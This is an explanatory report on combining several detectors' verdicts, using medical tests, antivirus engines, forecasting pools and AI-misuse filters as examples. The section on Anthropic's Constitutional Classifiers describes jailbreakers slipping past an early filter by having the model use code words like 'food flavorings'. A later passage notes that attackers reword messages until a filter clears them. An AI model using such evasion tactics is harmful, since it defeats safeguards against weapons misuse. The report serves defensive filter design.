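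Two filters flagged the question about network traffic and one cleared it. If the company's filters behaved as in the example, about three in four messages with this split would be harmless, even though most of the filters flagged them. The company already has the count and can report it to the manager, who would also need the base rate to interpret it. If 10% of messages were misuse instead of 1%, the same split would mean a 79% probability of misuse.

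When tests disagree, one method in Fanshawe and colleagues' review labels a random share of the cases positive and the rest negative. The share is chosen to keep the overall error rates within set limits. Two patients with identical results can then receive different diagnoses, which would be hard to defend to either of them.

### When counting flags is the wrong rule

Counting flags is only one way to turn several results into a verdict. Two detectors can produce four patterns, and a rule can assign either verdict to each pattern, so there are 2⁴ = 16 rules. Three detectors allow 256 rules and four allow 65,536. Böttcher and colleagues call a rule efficient if no other rule improves sensitivity or specificity without worsening the other. For two detectors that both beat chance, the efficient rules are "all", "any" and using one of the two detectors on its own.

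If the detectors are equally good, as in the reference example, no other rule beats counting flags. If they differ, another rule may be better. Böttcher and colleagues searched all 256 rules for three rapid COVID-19 tests. The Abbott test had a sensitivity of 74.8% and a specificity of 99.7%, the Innova test 68.1% and 99.0%, and the Siemens test 68.7% and 100%. The first four rows below are the efficient rules they found, except the two that give everyone the same result. The last two rows apply the same formulas to the majority and "all" rules.

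| Positive if | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens is positive | 68.7% | 0% | yes |
| Siemens is positive, or both others are | 84.6% | 0.003% | yes |
| Siemens or Abbott is positive | 92.1% | 0.3% | yes |
| Any test is positive | 97.5% | 1.3% | yes |
| At least two tests are positive | 79.1% | 0.003% | no |
| All three tests are positive | 35.0% | 0% | no |

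A majority rule has the same false-positive rate as the second rule but catches fewer infections. The "all" rule catches about half as many infections as the Siemens test alone. The Siemens test had no measured false positives, so requiring another test to confirm its positives only loses real cases.

This ranking depends on the exact specificity of the Siemens test, though, and the 95% confidence interval for that figure ran from 98% to 100%. At 98%, the test would produce more false positives than either of the other tests, and the first two rules would lose their advantage. A company that wants to give one filter a special role first needs to measure that filter's false-positive rate accurately.

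### Running detectors in stages

Under "all", a single filter can clear a message, so the company can run its filters one after another and stop checking a message once a filter clears it. In the reference example, the first filter examines all 10,000 messages and flags 585. The second examines only those 585 and flags about 106, and the third examines those 106. The company runs about 10,700 checks instead of 30,000 and reaches the same verdicts.

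Other rules save less when misuse is rare. Under "any", the company can stop at the first flag, but most messages have none, so it still needs about 28,400 checks. For a majority, it can run two filters on every message and use the third as a tie-breaker on the 959 where they disagree, for a total of about 21,000 checks. With two detectors like the company's filters, "all" saves more than "any" when the base rate is below about 53%, according to a formula from Böttcher and colleagues.

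The order of the detectors doesn't change the error rates, but it does change the cost, so the cheap one normally goes first. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, simulated COVID-19 testing of 100,000 people with a 30-minute antigen test (70% sensitivity, 97% specificity) and a laboratory PCR test that took a day (90% and 98%). They first assumed that 20% of the people were infected, as might be true in a hospital:

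| Procedure | Infections found (of 20,000) | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Antigen test only | 14,000 | 2,400 |
| PCR test only | 18,000 | 1,600 |
| PCR for antigen positives ("all") | 12,600 | 48 |
| PCR for antigen negatives ("any") | 19,400 | 3,952 |

Checking only the antigen positives took 16,400 PCR tests instead of 100,000. In a second scenario, closer to border screening, 0.05% of people were infected and the number of PCR tests fell to 3,034. When infection is that rare, two positive results are still weak evidence. About 32 infected and 60 uninfected people would test positive twice, so only about a third of the confirmed cases would be real.

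The main weakness of a staged "all" rule is that later detectors never check what the first one clears. The company's first filter clears 10 cases of misuse, about 8 of which both other filters would have flagged. The usual remedy is to lower the threshold at the first stage, where a flag only triggers another check. If the company lowered the first filter's threshold until it flagged 99% of misuse and 20% of harmless messages, a second filter would have to examine 2,079 messages instead of 585. Together, the two would catch 89 cases of misuse instead of 81, but raise 99 false alarms instead of 25.

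Fanshawe and colleagues warn that staging can also bias measured error rates. The second filter checks only the messages that the first one flagged, which creates a problem similar to verification bias. The remedy is again to take a random sample, this time running it through every filter.

Some doctors use a third arrangement, "believe the extreme". They accept a clear result from the first test and give the second test only to patients whose first result was indeterminate. For a filter that produces a score, this would mean sending only items with middle-range scores to the next stage.

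### Anthropic's two-stage filter

Anthropic uses staged filters to protect its Claude models against jailbreaks, especially attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It calls the filters Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on artificial examples generated from a constitution, a written list of what is and isn't allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes four versions.

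The oldest version used one filter for users' messages and another for the model's replies. Attackers got past it by having the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the reply looked harmless on its own. The second version used a single filter that read the reply together with the message. It was harder to get past but cost 50% more to run. The third version put a smaller filter first, which passed about 10% of traffic on to the larger one.

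In the fourth version, the first stage is a probe that reads Claude's internal state while Claude writes a reply. The probe needs almost no extra computation because Claude has already done most of it. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second filter, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The table compares the versions, and its last column counts attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden test questions.

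| Version | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused | Serious attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for messages and replies | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One filter for both | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small filter, then large filter | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then filter | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the original system. The security results point the same way, but the last three versions had only one, two and five serious attacks, so the differences between them could be chance.

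How much the refusal rate improved depends on which earlier version is used for comparison. Anthropic compares the final version's 0.05% with the 0.38% it had reported for the original system, a drop of 87%. Compared with the oldest version in the table, which Cunningham and colleagues tested themselves, the drop is about a third, and the two versions in between refused slightly less often than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system scored real traffic. It includes any correct refusals, so the share of traffic wrongly refused can't be higher. Fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges ended in a refusal, so the first stage could raise many false alarms without users noticing.

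The design resembles an "all" rule in one respect, because an exchange that the probe clears goes no further. Under a strict "all" rule, however, the second filter would also have to flag the exchange on its own. Anthropic's system combines the two scores instead, as log odds:

**final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score**

Suppose the system refuses whenever the final score is above 0. If the probe gives 4 and the filter gives −1, the final score is 1.75 and the system refuses, although the filter alone would have cleared the exchange. A strongly positive score from one detector can outweigh a slightly negative score from the other, which is impossible once the system has reduced both scores to flags and clears.

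### Counting votes on VirusTotal

Antivirus researchers have been counting votes for many years using VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a file and see which of about 70 antivirus engines flag it. VirusTotal gives no overall verdict, so users have to decide how many flags are enough to call a file malicious.

Researchers who use VirusTotal have set very different thresholds for calling a file malicious. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) surveyed 115 research papers from 2008 to 2018 that used the site, 93 of which explained how they labelled files. Fifty of those 93 required only one engine to flag the file. Others required between two and 40 flags, or a share of the engines, and four required at least half. Few gave evidence for their choice.

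The "any" rule is risky with so many engines. If 65 engines each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files and their errors were independent, 48% of harmless files would get at least one flag. Only about one in 2,000 would get five or more.

Zhu and colleagues also tested how stable the verdicts were. They took 14,423 Windows program files that were new to VirusTotal and had 65 engines rescan them daily for over a year. The engines changed their labels 2.57 million times. About two thirds of these changes belonged to brief glitches, in which an engine switched its label and switched back at the next scan. Most changes followed an update to the engine, but in 15% of changes, the engine's version and update date were the same on both days.

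How often the verdict changed depended on the threshold. When one flag was enough, 41.6% of files were judged malicious on some days and harmless on others. With a threshold of two, only 3.1% changed, because a single engine's glitch could no longer decide the verdict by itself. Any threshold from 2 to 31 kept the share below 10%. It rose to 30.2% at 40 and 45% at 50, probably because many malicious files had about that many flags, so small changes moved them across the threshold. Yet 104 of the 115 papers had looked up each file only once. The researchers recommend scanning a file on three consecutive days to remove the glitches. Doing so cut the share of changing verdicts under "any" from 41.6% to 14.3%.

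A stable verdict can still be wrong, so Zhu and colleagues also tested accuracy. They made 120 new malicious files by obfuscating known ransomware, which means scrambling its code to make it hard to analyse. Makers of legitimate software also obfuscate programs to prevent copying, so the team prepared 80 obfuscated harmless files and 156 ordinary ones. With the ordinary harmless files, thresholds between 2 and 15 worked well. With the obfuscated ones, about a quarter of the engines flagged more than 70% of the harmless files, apparently reacting to the obfuscation itself. The threshold then had to be between 45 and 55 for 95% of "malicious" verdicts to be right, and at that level the rule caught only about half of the malware. The test used few files and all the malware was ransomware, but the results show that the best threshold depends on what the harmless files are like.

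#### Engines that vote together

Counting votes also assumes that each engine adds new information. Zhu and colleagues found a group of six engines, including BitDefender, GData and Emsisoft, whose labels were nearly identical over time for 98% of the files. If BitDefender wrongly flags a file, the other five may flag it too, which is enough to pass a threshold of five. A second group contained Microsoft's engine, two from McAfee and one from Cyren. Some of the similarities arose because engines shared technology or an owner. For example, ZoneAlarm uses Kaspersky's engine, and AVG and Avast had merged into one company.

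Some engines often changed a label within a week after another engine made the same change. F-Secure, AegisLab, Comodo and Arcabit did this most. Their flags may add little to earlier ones, although the timing alone can't prove that one company copied another.

#### Engines with a good reputation

Ten of the surveyed papers used only engines that their authors trusted. The lists had little in common. Only two of one team's five trusted engines were on another team's list. On the obfuscated files, several reputable engines, including Microsoft's, McAfee's and Symantec's, caught most of the malware but also flagged most of the harmless files. Kaspersky's engine did well, and so did Jiangmin and Zillya, which were on none of the lists the researchers examined.

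An engine's reputation may also come from a different version of the product. Salem, Banescu and Pretschner (2020), in *Maat*, found that VirusTotal's version of BitDefender detected none of ten malicious Android apps, while the version in Google's app store detected seven. VirusTotal appeared to be running a version made for Windows. Engine quality also varies with the task. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal*, tested VirusTotal's engines for web addresses on their own phishing sites, and even the best engine missed 30%.

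### Learning the rule from past reports

Salem and colleagues set out to replace fixed thresholds after noticing a problem with how a published research collection labeled two nearly identical Android apps, both of which were adware. In 2013, 14 of 60 engines flagged one app and none flagged the other, so the collection listed the first as malicious and the second as harmless. In 2018, 17 engines flagged each app. Six months later, the counts were 11 and 10. By then, researchers would have called both apps malicious if they required one flag, and harmless if they required flags from half of the engines.

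Their system, Maat, learns a rule from past VirusTotal reports on apps whose true nature is already known. It works in four steps:

1. It finds the engines that labelled at least 90% of the known apps correctly and rarely changed their labels.
2. It turns each report into a list of numbers. These include the labels from the chosen engines, the total number of flags, the age of the report and the permissions that the app requests. A simpler version uses only the labels, from all engines.
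3. It can drop the numbers that turn out to be uninformative.
4. It trains a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote on the final label. Each tree asks a series of questions, such as how many engines flagged the app and whether a particular engine did.

A rule of this kind can give more weight to a flag from one engine than from another, and it can treat a missing result differently from a negative one. On apps the researchers had examined by hand, Maat's labels were more consistently accurate over time than labels from fixed thresholds. Detectors trained on Maat's labels also classified new apps better.

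Maat still needs retraining as the engines change. Eighteen engines passed the 90% test on the main collection, but only five passed it on every collection compared over the same period. In 2024, *Android Malware Family Labeling Perspectives from the Industry* reported that changes in VirusTotal's results were still making companies' labels for types of malware inconsistent.

Maat's training examples also leave out the hardest cases, the apps that only a few engines flagged, which is where users most need help. The malicious apps came from a collection limited to apps flagged by at least half of the engines, and the harmless ones were apps that no engine had flagged. The 200 apps that the researchers labelled by hand had no such restriction, so they are a fairer test, though a small one. A company that trains its own rule on past messages should include plenty of labelled examples on which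 its detectors disagree.

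## Pooling probabilities as forecasters do

Counting flags treats every flag from a filter as equal evidence. In the reference example, a flag means a 15.4% chance of misuse on average. A filter's scores might separate strong flags from weak ones, as in this invented breakdown of its 585 flags:

| Score | Flags | Misuse | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Just above the threshold | 525 | 42 | 8% |

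Suppose two of three filters flag a message, the third clears it, and the filters' errors are independent. The probability of misuse is 99% if both flags come with high scores, but 7% if both scores are just above the threshold. A company that only counts flags would give 26% in both cases.

A company with calibrated filters can avoid this loss by combining the filters' probabilities. Forecasting researchers call this pooling and have studied it mainly as a way to turn several people's estimates of something, such as an election result, into one figure.

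### The main pools

The linear pool is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. The median is the middle one. The logarithmic pool averages the log odds and then converts the result back to a probability:

**pooled log odds = (1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))**

Here n is the number of detectors and pᵢ is the probability from detector i. Multiplying the n odds and taking the nth root gives the same answer, which is why many researchers call this pool the geometric mean of odds.

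The pools differ most when one detector is very confident. In this table, two detectors give a message a 10% probability of misuse and the third varies:

| Third detector | Linear pool | Median | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 6.7% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 6.7% | 10% | 2.3% |
| 99.9% | 40% | 10% | 70% |
| 99.9999% | 40% | 10% | 96% |

One of three detectors can move the linear pool by at most 33 percentage points, and it cannot move the median outside the range of the other two detectors' probabilities. It can move the logarithmic pool without limit. That helps if the detector has strong evidence, but some current filters make many of their mistakes with extreme confidence. A probability of exactly 0 forces the logarithmic pool to 0 whatever the other detectors report. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sets the pooled figure to 0.5 if one forecaster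 gives 0 and another gives 1. A company can avoid the problem by keeping every probability between, for example, 0.1% and 99.9%.

The linear pool keeps the probabilities of competing categories adding up to 100%. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three experts and three possible outcomes, which applies equally to three detectors that sort essays into "human", "mixed" and "AI". Each detector gives 50% to a different category and 25% to each of the other two. The linear pool gives every category a third. The logarithmic pool gives each category 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, so the company would have to rescale the figures.

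The logarithmic pool works better than the mean when the base rate changes. Suppose the company calibrated its filters on a test set in which half the messages were misuse. On that set, a message has a 94.7% chance of being misuse if a filter flags it and a 9.5% chance if the filter clears it. Now suppose two filters flag a message and one clears it, and the real base rate is 1%. Adjusting each probability to that base rate and then taking the mean gives 10%, while taking the mean first and then adjusting gives 2%. The logarithmic pool gives 3% in either order, because the adjustment adds the same amount to every filter's log odds.

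### Why averages are underconfident

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never itself calibrated. It also lacks sharpness, which means that it stays too far from 0 and 1. In the reference example, each filter's two probabilities (15.4% for a flag and 0.1% for a clear) are perfectly calibrated. If the filters' errors are independent, the averages are still far from the true shares of misuse:

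| Flags | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | True share of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.4% | 15.4% | 98% |
| 2 | 10.3% | 3.2% | 26% |
| 1 | 5.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

An average always lies between its lowest and highest inputs. When three filters each detect separate evidence of misuse, the combined probability of misuse should be higher than any one filter's, but an average can't be. Ranjan and Gneiting correct the linear pool, which is a weighted average, with a curve fitted to known outcomes.

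### Extremizing

Another remedy is extremizing, which moves the pooled figure further from the base rate:

**pooled log odds = base log odds + d × (mean log odds − base log odds)**

The factor d sets how far the figure moves. With d = 1, the formula is the ordinary logarithmic pool, which is the right choice if all the filters use the same evidence and interpret it correctly. They then all give the same probability, and the second and third filters add no information.

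If the n filters are conditionally independent, d should be n. By Bayes' rule, a filter's log odds are the base log odds plus the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, so the difference in brackets is the average of the log likelihood ratios. Multiplying it by n gives their sum, which is the logarithm of the product of the likelihood ratios. For two flags and a clear, the base log odds are −4.6 and the difference is 1.18. With d = 3, the pooled log odds are −4.6 + 3 × 1.18 ≈ −1.1, a probability of 26%, which matches the count in the reference example.

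| d | Two flags and a clear | Three flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 6% | 44% |
| 2 | 10% | 77% |
| 3 | 26% | 98% |

The same three flags can support a figure of 15% or 98%, depending on how much evidence the filters share, and it is impossible to tell from the flags alone which is right. The choice of d matters less for the network question, where the filters disagree, because that message is more likely to be harmless than misuse at every value of d in the table.

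Many forecasting studies extremize away from 50% instead of the base rate, which would be a serious mistake when misuse is rare. Tripling the raw log odds for three flags gives a probability of 0.6%, lower than for a message that no filter has examined, because the calculation counts the rarity of misuse three times. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a simpler example, in which two experts with independent evidence both arrive at 25%. The combined answer is 10% if they started from 50%, but 50% if they started from 10%.

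### How far to extremize

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity*, derived the factor from how much the experts' information overlaps. In the simplest version of their model, every expert has the same amount of information and shares a fraction λ of it with each other expert. If each expert has only a small part of all the relevant information, their formula reduces to approximately:

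**d ≈ n / (1 + (n − 1) × λ)**

The factor d falls from n with no overlap to 1 with complete overlap. For three experts who share half their information with each other, d is about 1.5, which would put three flags at 44% in the reference example. If they share 90%, d is only 1.07. These figures are approximate because the model uses the probit scale, which is similar but not identical to log odds. Measuring how much information real detectors share is a separate problem.

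The model fits one finding from the Good Judgment Project, a large tournament in which volunteers forecast international events. Extremizing generally improved the average forecast, but the averages from teams of "superforecasters", the top 2%, needed little or none. Satopää and colleagues attribute this to overlapping knowledge within the teams, whose members knew a lot and worked together.

In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), Satopää, Baron and others pooled forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The logarithmic pool beat the mean and the median, and extremizing improved it further. The best factor was between 1.16 and 3.92, a wide range for a company that wants to borrow a number. In the reference example, three flags would give a probability of 22% at one end of that range and 99.9% at the other. The researchers also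 chose the factor after the outcomes were known, which tends to make a method look more accurate than it is.

#### A factor for unknown overlap

In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) looked for an extremizing factor that works reasonably well when nobody knows how much information the experts share. They scored each rule by its improvement over the base rate, as a fraction of the improvement possible with all the experts' information. For three experts, picking one at random guarantees a score of 0.333, averaging guarantees 0.520, and averaging then extremizing guarantees 0.596. The extremizing factor used for this last guarantee approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows.

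They also proved that no fixed factor can do very well in all cases. Their proof compares experts who all receive the same signal with experts who receive independent ones. For three experts, the scores work out as follows:

| d | Same signal | Independent signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 |

A negative score means the pooled estimate is worse than the base rate alone. Treating three copies of one opinion as independent therefore does much more damage than the opposite mistake.

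The guarantee assumes, roughly, that each new piece of information is worth less the more one already knows. The guarantee fails when clues matter only in combination. Neyman and Roughgarden describe two experts who each see one random bit and must predict whether the bits differ. Each expert can only answer 50%, although the two bits together determine the answer. The code-word attacks on Anthropic's early filters posed a similar problem. Pooling the scores of two filters that each read half of an exchange cannot replace a filter that reads all of it.

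Neyman and Roughgarden's results are for estimates of quantities such as economic growth, so applying them to log odds is an extrapolation. It worked fairly well on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Extremizing away from the questions' base rate gave a Brier score of 0.106, where lower is better. The logarithmic pool scored 0.116, the median 0.121 and the mean 0.122. However, the 36% base rate was known only after the questions had resolved. Extremizing away from 50% scored 0.111.

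### Pooling AI forecasters

Language models that make forecasts resemble detectors more closely than human forecasters do, because they often learn from similar data and answer the same prompt. Studies of these models give less support to the logarithmic pool.

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models about 94 events that were settled after the models' training data ended. The mean had a Brier score of 0.313 (lower is better), the median scored 0.343, and the logarithmic pool did worse than both. All three did worse than answering 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.25, so the models must often have been confident and wrong. The mean's underconfidence is probably an advantage in that situation, because it pulls extreme answers towards the middle. A pool with weights fitted to earlier questions scored 0.241.

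Peng and colleagues tested whether two weaker AI forecasters can together equal a stronger one. They compared 1,121 pairs with the best single forecaster in each pair's group:

| Pool | Pairs that matched or beat the best forecaster | Pairs that matched or beat both members |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Logarithmic, equal weights | 4.6% | 61.5% |
| Linear, fitted weights | 28.1% | 95.7% |
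| Logarithmic, fitted weights | 7.5% | 91.2% |

With equal weights, the choice between the two pools made little difference. Adding more forecasters did not reliably help. With fitted linear weights, at least one pair equalled the best forecaster in 11 of the 16 groups. At least one trio did so in 12 groups, but sets of four and five did so in only 11.

Pooling can also make results worse when one source is much better than the rest. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested 20 language models and several people in a tournament about new business ventures. Every combination it tried did worse than the best model alone, including a combination of the top three. A company that gives equal weight to one excellent filter and two poor ones could lose accuracy in the same way.

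Averaging repeated answers from one system is safer. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that the average of several independent runs was far more accurate than a single run, though runs after the first handful added little. Averaging removes some of the randomness in a model's output, but not the errors the model makes on every run.

### When a plain average is safer

The choice of pool matters most when only one detector recognises a rare but serious danger. Suppose one of the company's filters gives a message a 10% chance of being a request for help with a biological weapon, and the other two give 0.001%. The linear pool gives 3.3% and the logarithmic pool 0.02%. If missing a real request is as bad as having to make 1,000 manual checks, the expected loss from ignoring the message is equivalent to 33 checks under the linear pool and about a fifth of a check under the logarithmic pool. The company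 would therefore check the message only if it used the linear pool.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the linear pool, which averages the sources' probabilities, for cases like this. If one source is well informed, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell which one it is, each source is equally likely to be the good one, so the mean of their probabilities is exactly right. The essay also notes that decisions about costs and benefits depend on probabilities, not log odds, and that an unreliable source can do only limited damage to a mean.

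Readers of *Average probabilities, not log odds* replied with cases that favour other pools. In one, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which makes a ticket look worth buying. A faulty filter that gave every message a 10% chance of involving weapons would distort the company's average in the same way. Another reader simulated forecasters who all follow the same developing evidence but stop watching at different times. The logarithmic pool did better because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from those who had watched longer.

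Knowing the base rate can settle part of this dispute. If 0.001% is the base rate of weapons requests, the two filters that reported it found no evidence either way. Extremizing away from that base rate with d = 3 then gives 10%, the same figure as the one filter that found evidence. But if the other two filters are good at recognising such requests, their probabilities should fall well below the base rate when they find nothing, which would lower the pooled figure. The company therefore needs to know how well each filter detects this kind of misuse before it can choose between the pools.

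### How detectors differ from forecasters

The main argument for extremizing is that forecasters have private information. One forecaster may read a local newspaper while another follows the news in English and Russian, so each has facts that the other lacks. The company's three filters all process the same message. Their different training and policies can lead them to detect different things, but their evidence is likely to overlap far more than the forecasters' does. An extremizing factor from a forecasting tournament could therefore be much too high for the filters.

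*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) shows why it is hard to correct for shared information once experts have reported. In its example, each expert sees one private signal and one signal that everyone shares, and the correct answer is the sum of the shared signal and all the private ones. Suppose the shared signal is 2 and three experts' private signals are 1, −1 and 3, so the correct answer is 5. Each expert adds the two signals they see, so the reports are 3, 1 and 5. Adding the reports counts the shared signal three times and gives 9, while averaging them gives 3. As the number of experts grows, the fraction of the uncertainty that any formula can remove using only the reports shrinks towards zero.

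The company can solve this problem by also asking an expert to predict what another will report. The best prediction is the shared signal, 2, so the company can subtract 2 from each report and count it once. Filters usually can't answer such a question, but the company can study how well one filter's score predicts another's on past messages.

Detectors may also face opponents. Nobody rewords a forecaster's question to mislead the forecaster, but someone who wants to misuse a chatbot can reword a message until a filter clears it. Suppose three filters each give a message a 90% probability of misuse, and the attacker then finds a wording that lowers one filter's probability to 0.0001%. The median stays at 90% and the linear pool falls to 60%, but the logarithmic pool falls to 4%. Setting a minimum of 0.1% for each filter's probability would keep the logarithmic pool at 30%. None of these pools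 offers much protection if the same wording fools all three filters.

Forecasters have better track records in one respect, because they learn who was right whenever a question resolves. The company rarely learns whether the messages its filters cleared were misuse. But it handles thousands of similar messages, while the geopolitical study had 69 questions. The company's reviewers can check a sample of the messages that all three filters flagged and count how many are misuse. If 60% are, and the filters behave as in the reference example, the right factor for three flags is about 1.7.

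## Shared errors and the number of independent opinions

In the reference example, three flags mean a 98% chance of misuse only if the filters make their mistakes independently. The best-known argument for asking several judges, the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, rests on the same assumption. If each member of a jury is right more often than chance and the members err independently, a majority vote is more accurate than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. When each member is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three members, 90% with nine, and 98% with 25. But if all 25 members take their opinion from the same newspaper, the majority is right only as often as the newspaper.

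The independence in question is conditional independence, which Salinas and Stanford (2024) illustrate with a dog in *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes*. Carol is more likely to be home after 6 pm, and her dog barks mostly when she is away. The dog barks 50% of the time before 6 pm and 30% after, so the hour and the barking are related. But once someone knows whether Carol is home, also knowing the hour doesn't help predict the barking. The hour and the barking are therefore conditionally independent clues to whether she is home, and their likelihood ratios can be multiplied. If the dog also barked at the evening traffic, multiplying them would no longer work, and someone would have to record how often each combination of clues occurs.

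In the same way, two accurate filters agree on most messages because both respond to misuse, and that agreement is harmless. The multiplication fails when the filters tend to make mistakes on the same messages.

### A shared blind spot

Suppose that all three filters wrongly flag the same 1% of harmless messages, such as questions from security homework. Each filter still clears 95% of harmless messages, so testing the filters one at a time would not reveal these shared errors. Of each filter's 495 false flags, 99 are now on the homework questions, and the other 396 are scattered independently over the remaining 9,801 harmless messages.

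| Flags | Misuse | Harmless, independent errors | Harmless, shared blind spot | Probability of misuse, independent errors | Probability of misuse, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.9 | 1.2 | 99.6 | 98% | 42% |
| 2 | 24.3 | 70.5 | 46.1 | 26% | 35% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1,340 | 1,094 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 8,488 | 8,660 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

Three flags are now only slightly stronger evidence of misuse than two. A message with two flags is more likely to be misuse than before. One filter cleared it, so it is not in the blind spot, and the filters raise fewer false flags on harmless messages outside the blind spot. For the question about network traffic, the probability of misuse rises from 26% to 35%. Even a much smaller blind spot would matter. If only 0.1% of harmless messages fooled all three filters, a message with three flags would have an 87% chance of being misuse.

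Filters can also miss the same cases. If 5 of the 100 cases of misuse got past all three filters, the "any" rule would miss about 5 cases instead of 0.1, even though each filter would still catch 90.

### Formulas for dependent results

Medical researchers allow for dependence by adding a covariance to the formulas for "any" and "all". In this case, the covariance is the share of items that both tests flag, minus the share that independence predicts. It needs one value for bad items and another for harmless ones. Mathevon, Foucras and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, give these formulas for two tests:

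- **"all":** sensitivity = s₁s₂ + cov(bad), specificity = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) − cov(harmless)
- **"any":** sensitivity = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) − cov(bad), specificity = c₁c₂ + cov(harmless)

With the blind spot, any two of the company's filters both flag 1.16% of harmless messages, while independence predicts 0.25%. The difference, about 0.0091, is the covariance. An "all" rule with two filters would raise 115 false alarms instead of 25, while the specificity of an "any" rule would improve from 90.25% to 91.2%. Positive covariances move both rules back towards the performance of a single filter, so the "all" rule loses some protection against false alarms and the "any" rule loses some protection against misses.

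Mathevon and colleagues tested 1,197 sheep for paratuberculosis, a bacterial infection. Two of their tests looked for antibodies in blood and the third for bacterial DNA in faeces. No test could establish for certain which sheep were infected, so the researchers compared statistical models of the results. In the best model, the two blood tests tended to miss the same infected sheep, and all three tests tended to give false positives for the same uninfected sheep. Models that treated the DNA test as independent of the blood tests fitted the data less well and made the tests look more accurate.

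#### When the dependence is unknown

A company that knows only each filter's separate error rates can still calculate the best and worst cases. These limits are called the Boole–Fréchet bounds. For n detectors:

- **"all":** sensitivity lies between the larger of 0 and (sum of sensitivities − (n − 1)), and the lowest single sensitivity
- **"any":** sensitivity lies between the highest single sensitivity, and the smaller of 1 and the sum of sensitivities

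For specificity, the two formulas change places. Böttcher and colleagues also give limits for the majority rule, but simple counting narrows them. The three filters make 30 misses in total on the 100 cases of misuse, and a majority verdict goes wrong only if at least two filters miss the same case, so it can miss at most 15. The company's filters then have these ranges:

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
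|---|---|---|
| Any of three | 90% to 100% | 85% to 95% |
| Majority of three | 85% to 100% | 92.5% to 100% |
| All three | 70% to 90% | 95% to 100% |

In the worst case, a majority vote of three filters is less accurate on both measures than a single filter. When all three filters flag, the chance of misuse could be anywhere from 12% to 100%. That range is too wide to act on, so the company has to measure the dependence between the filters.

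#### Dependence between nine antibody tests

Böttcher and colleagues measured dependence between nine rapid COVID-19 antibody tests, using blood samples from people with confirmed infections and samples taken before the pandemic. For each of the 36 pairs of tests, they divided the share of infected people who tested positive on both by the share expected if the tests were independent. The average ratio was 1.42.

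If two tests each detect 60% of infections and their results are independent, both will be positive for 36% of infected people. With a ratio of 1.42, that share rises to 51%. An "any" rule would then find 69% of infections instead of 84%, so the second test would add 9 percentage points instead of 24.

The researchers calculated the same ratio for negative results in uninfected people, and it averaged 0.99. When specificity is high, this ratio can stay close to 1, the value for independent tests, even if the tests share many of their false positives. In the example with the blind spot, the ratio for two clears is 1.01, although two filters wrongly flag the same message more than four times as often as they would if their errors were independent. A company that worries about false alarms should therefore calculate the ratio for flags.

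### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes is the number of independent detectors that would carry as much information as a correlated panel:

**effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation)**

Here k is the number of detectors. To find the correlation, the company marks each detector's answer on each labelled item as 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right. It then calculates the correlation between the marks for every pair of detectors and takes the mean.

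The formula comes from the variance of an average. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) explains that when k errors have the same variance and the same correlation ρ with each other, the variance of their average is the variance of one error multiplied by ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. For independent errors, the multiplier is 1/k. Setting the first multiplier equal to one over the effective number of votes gives the formula. As the panel grows, the multiplier can't fall below ρ, so the effective number of votes can't rise above 1/ρ:

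| Mean correlation | 3 detectors | 5 detectors | 9 detectors | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

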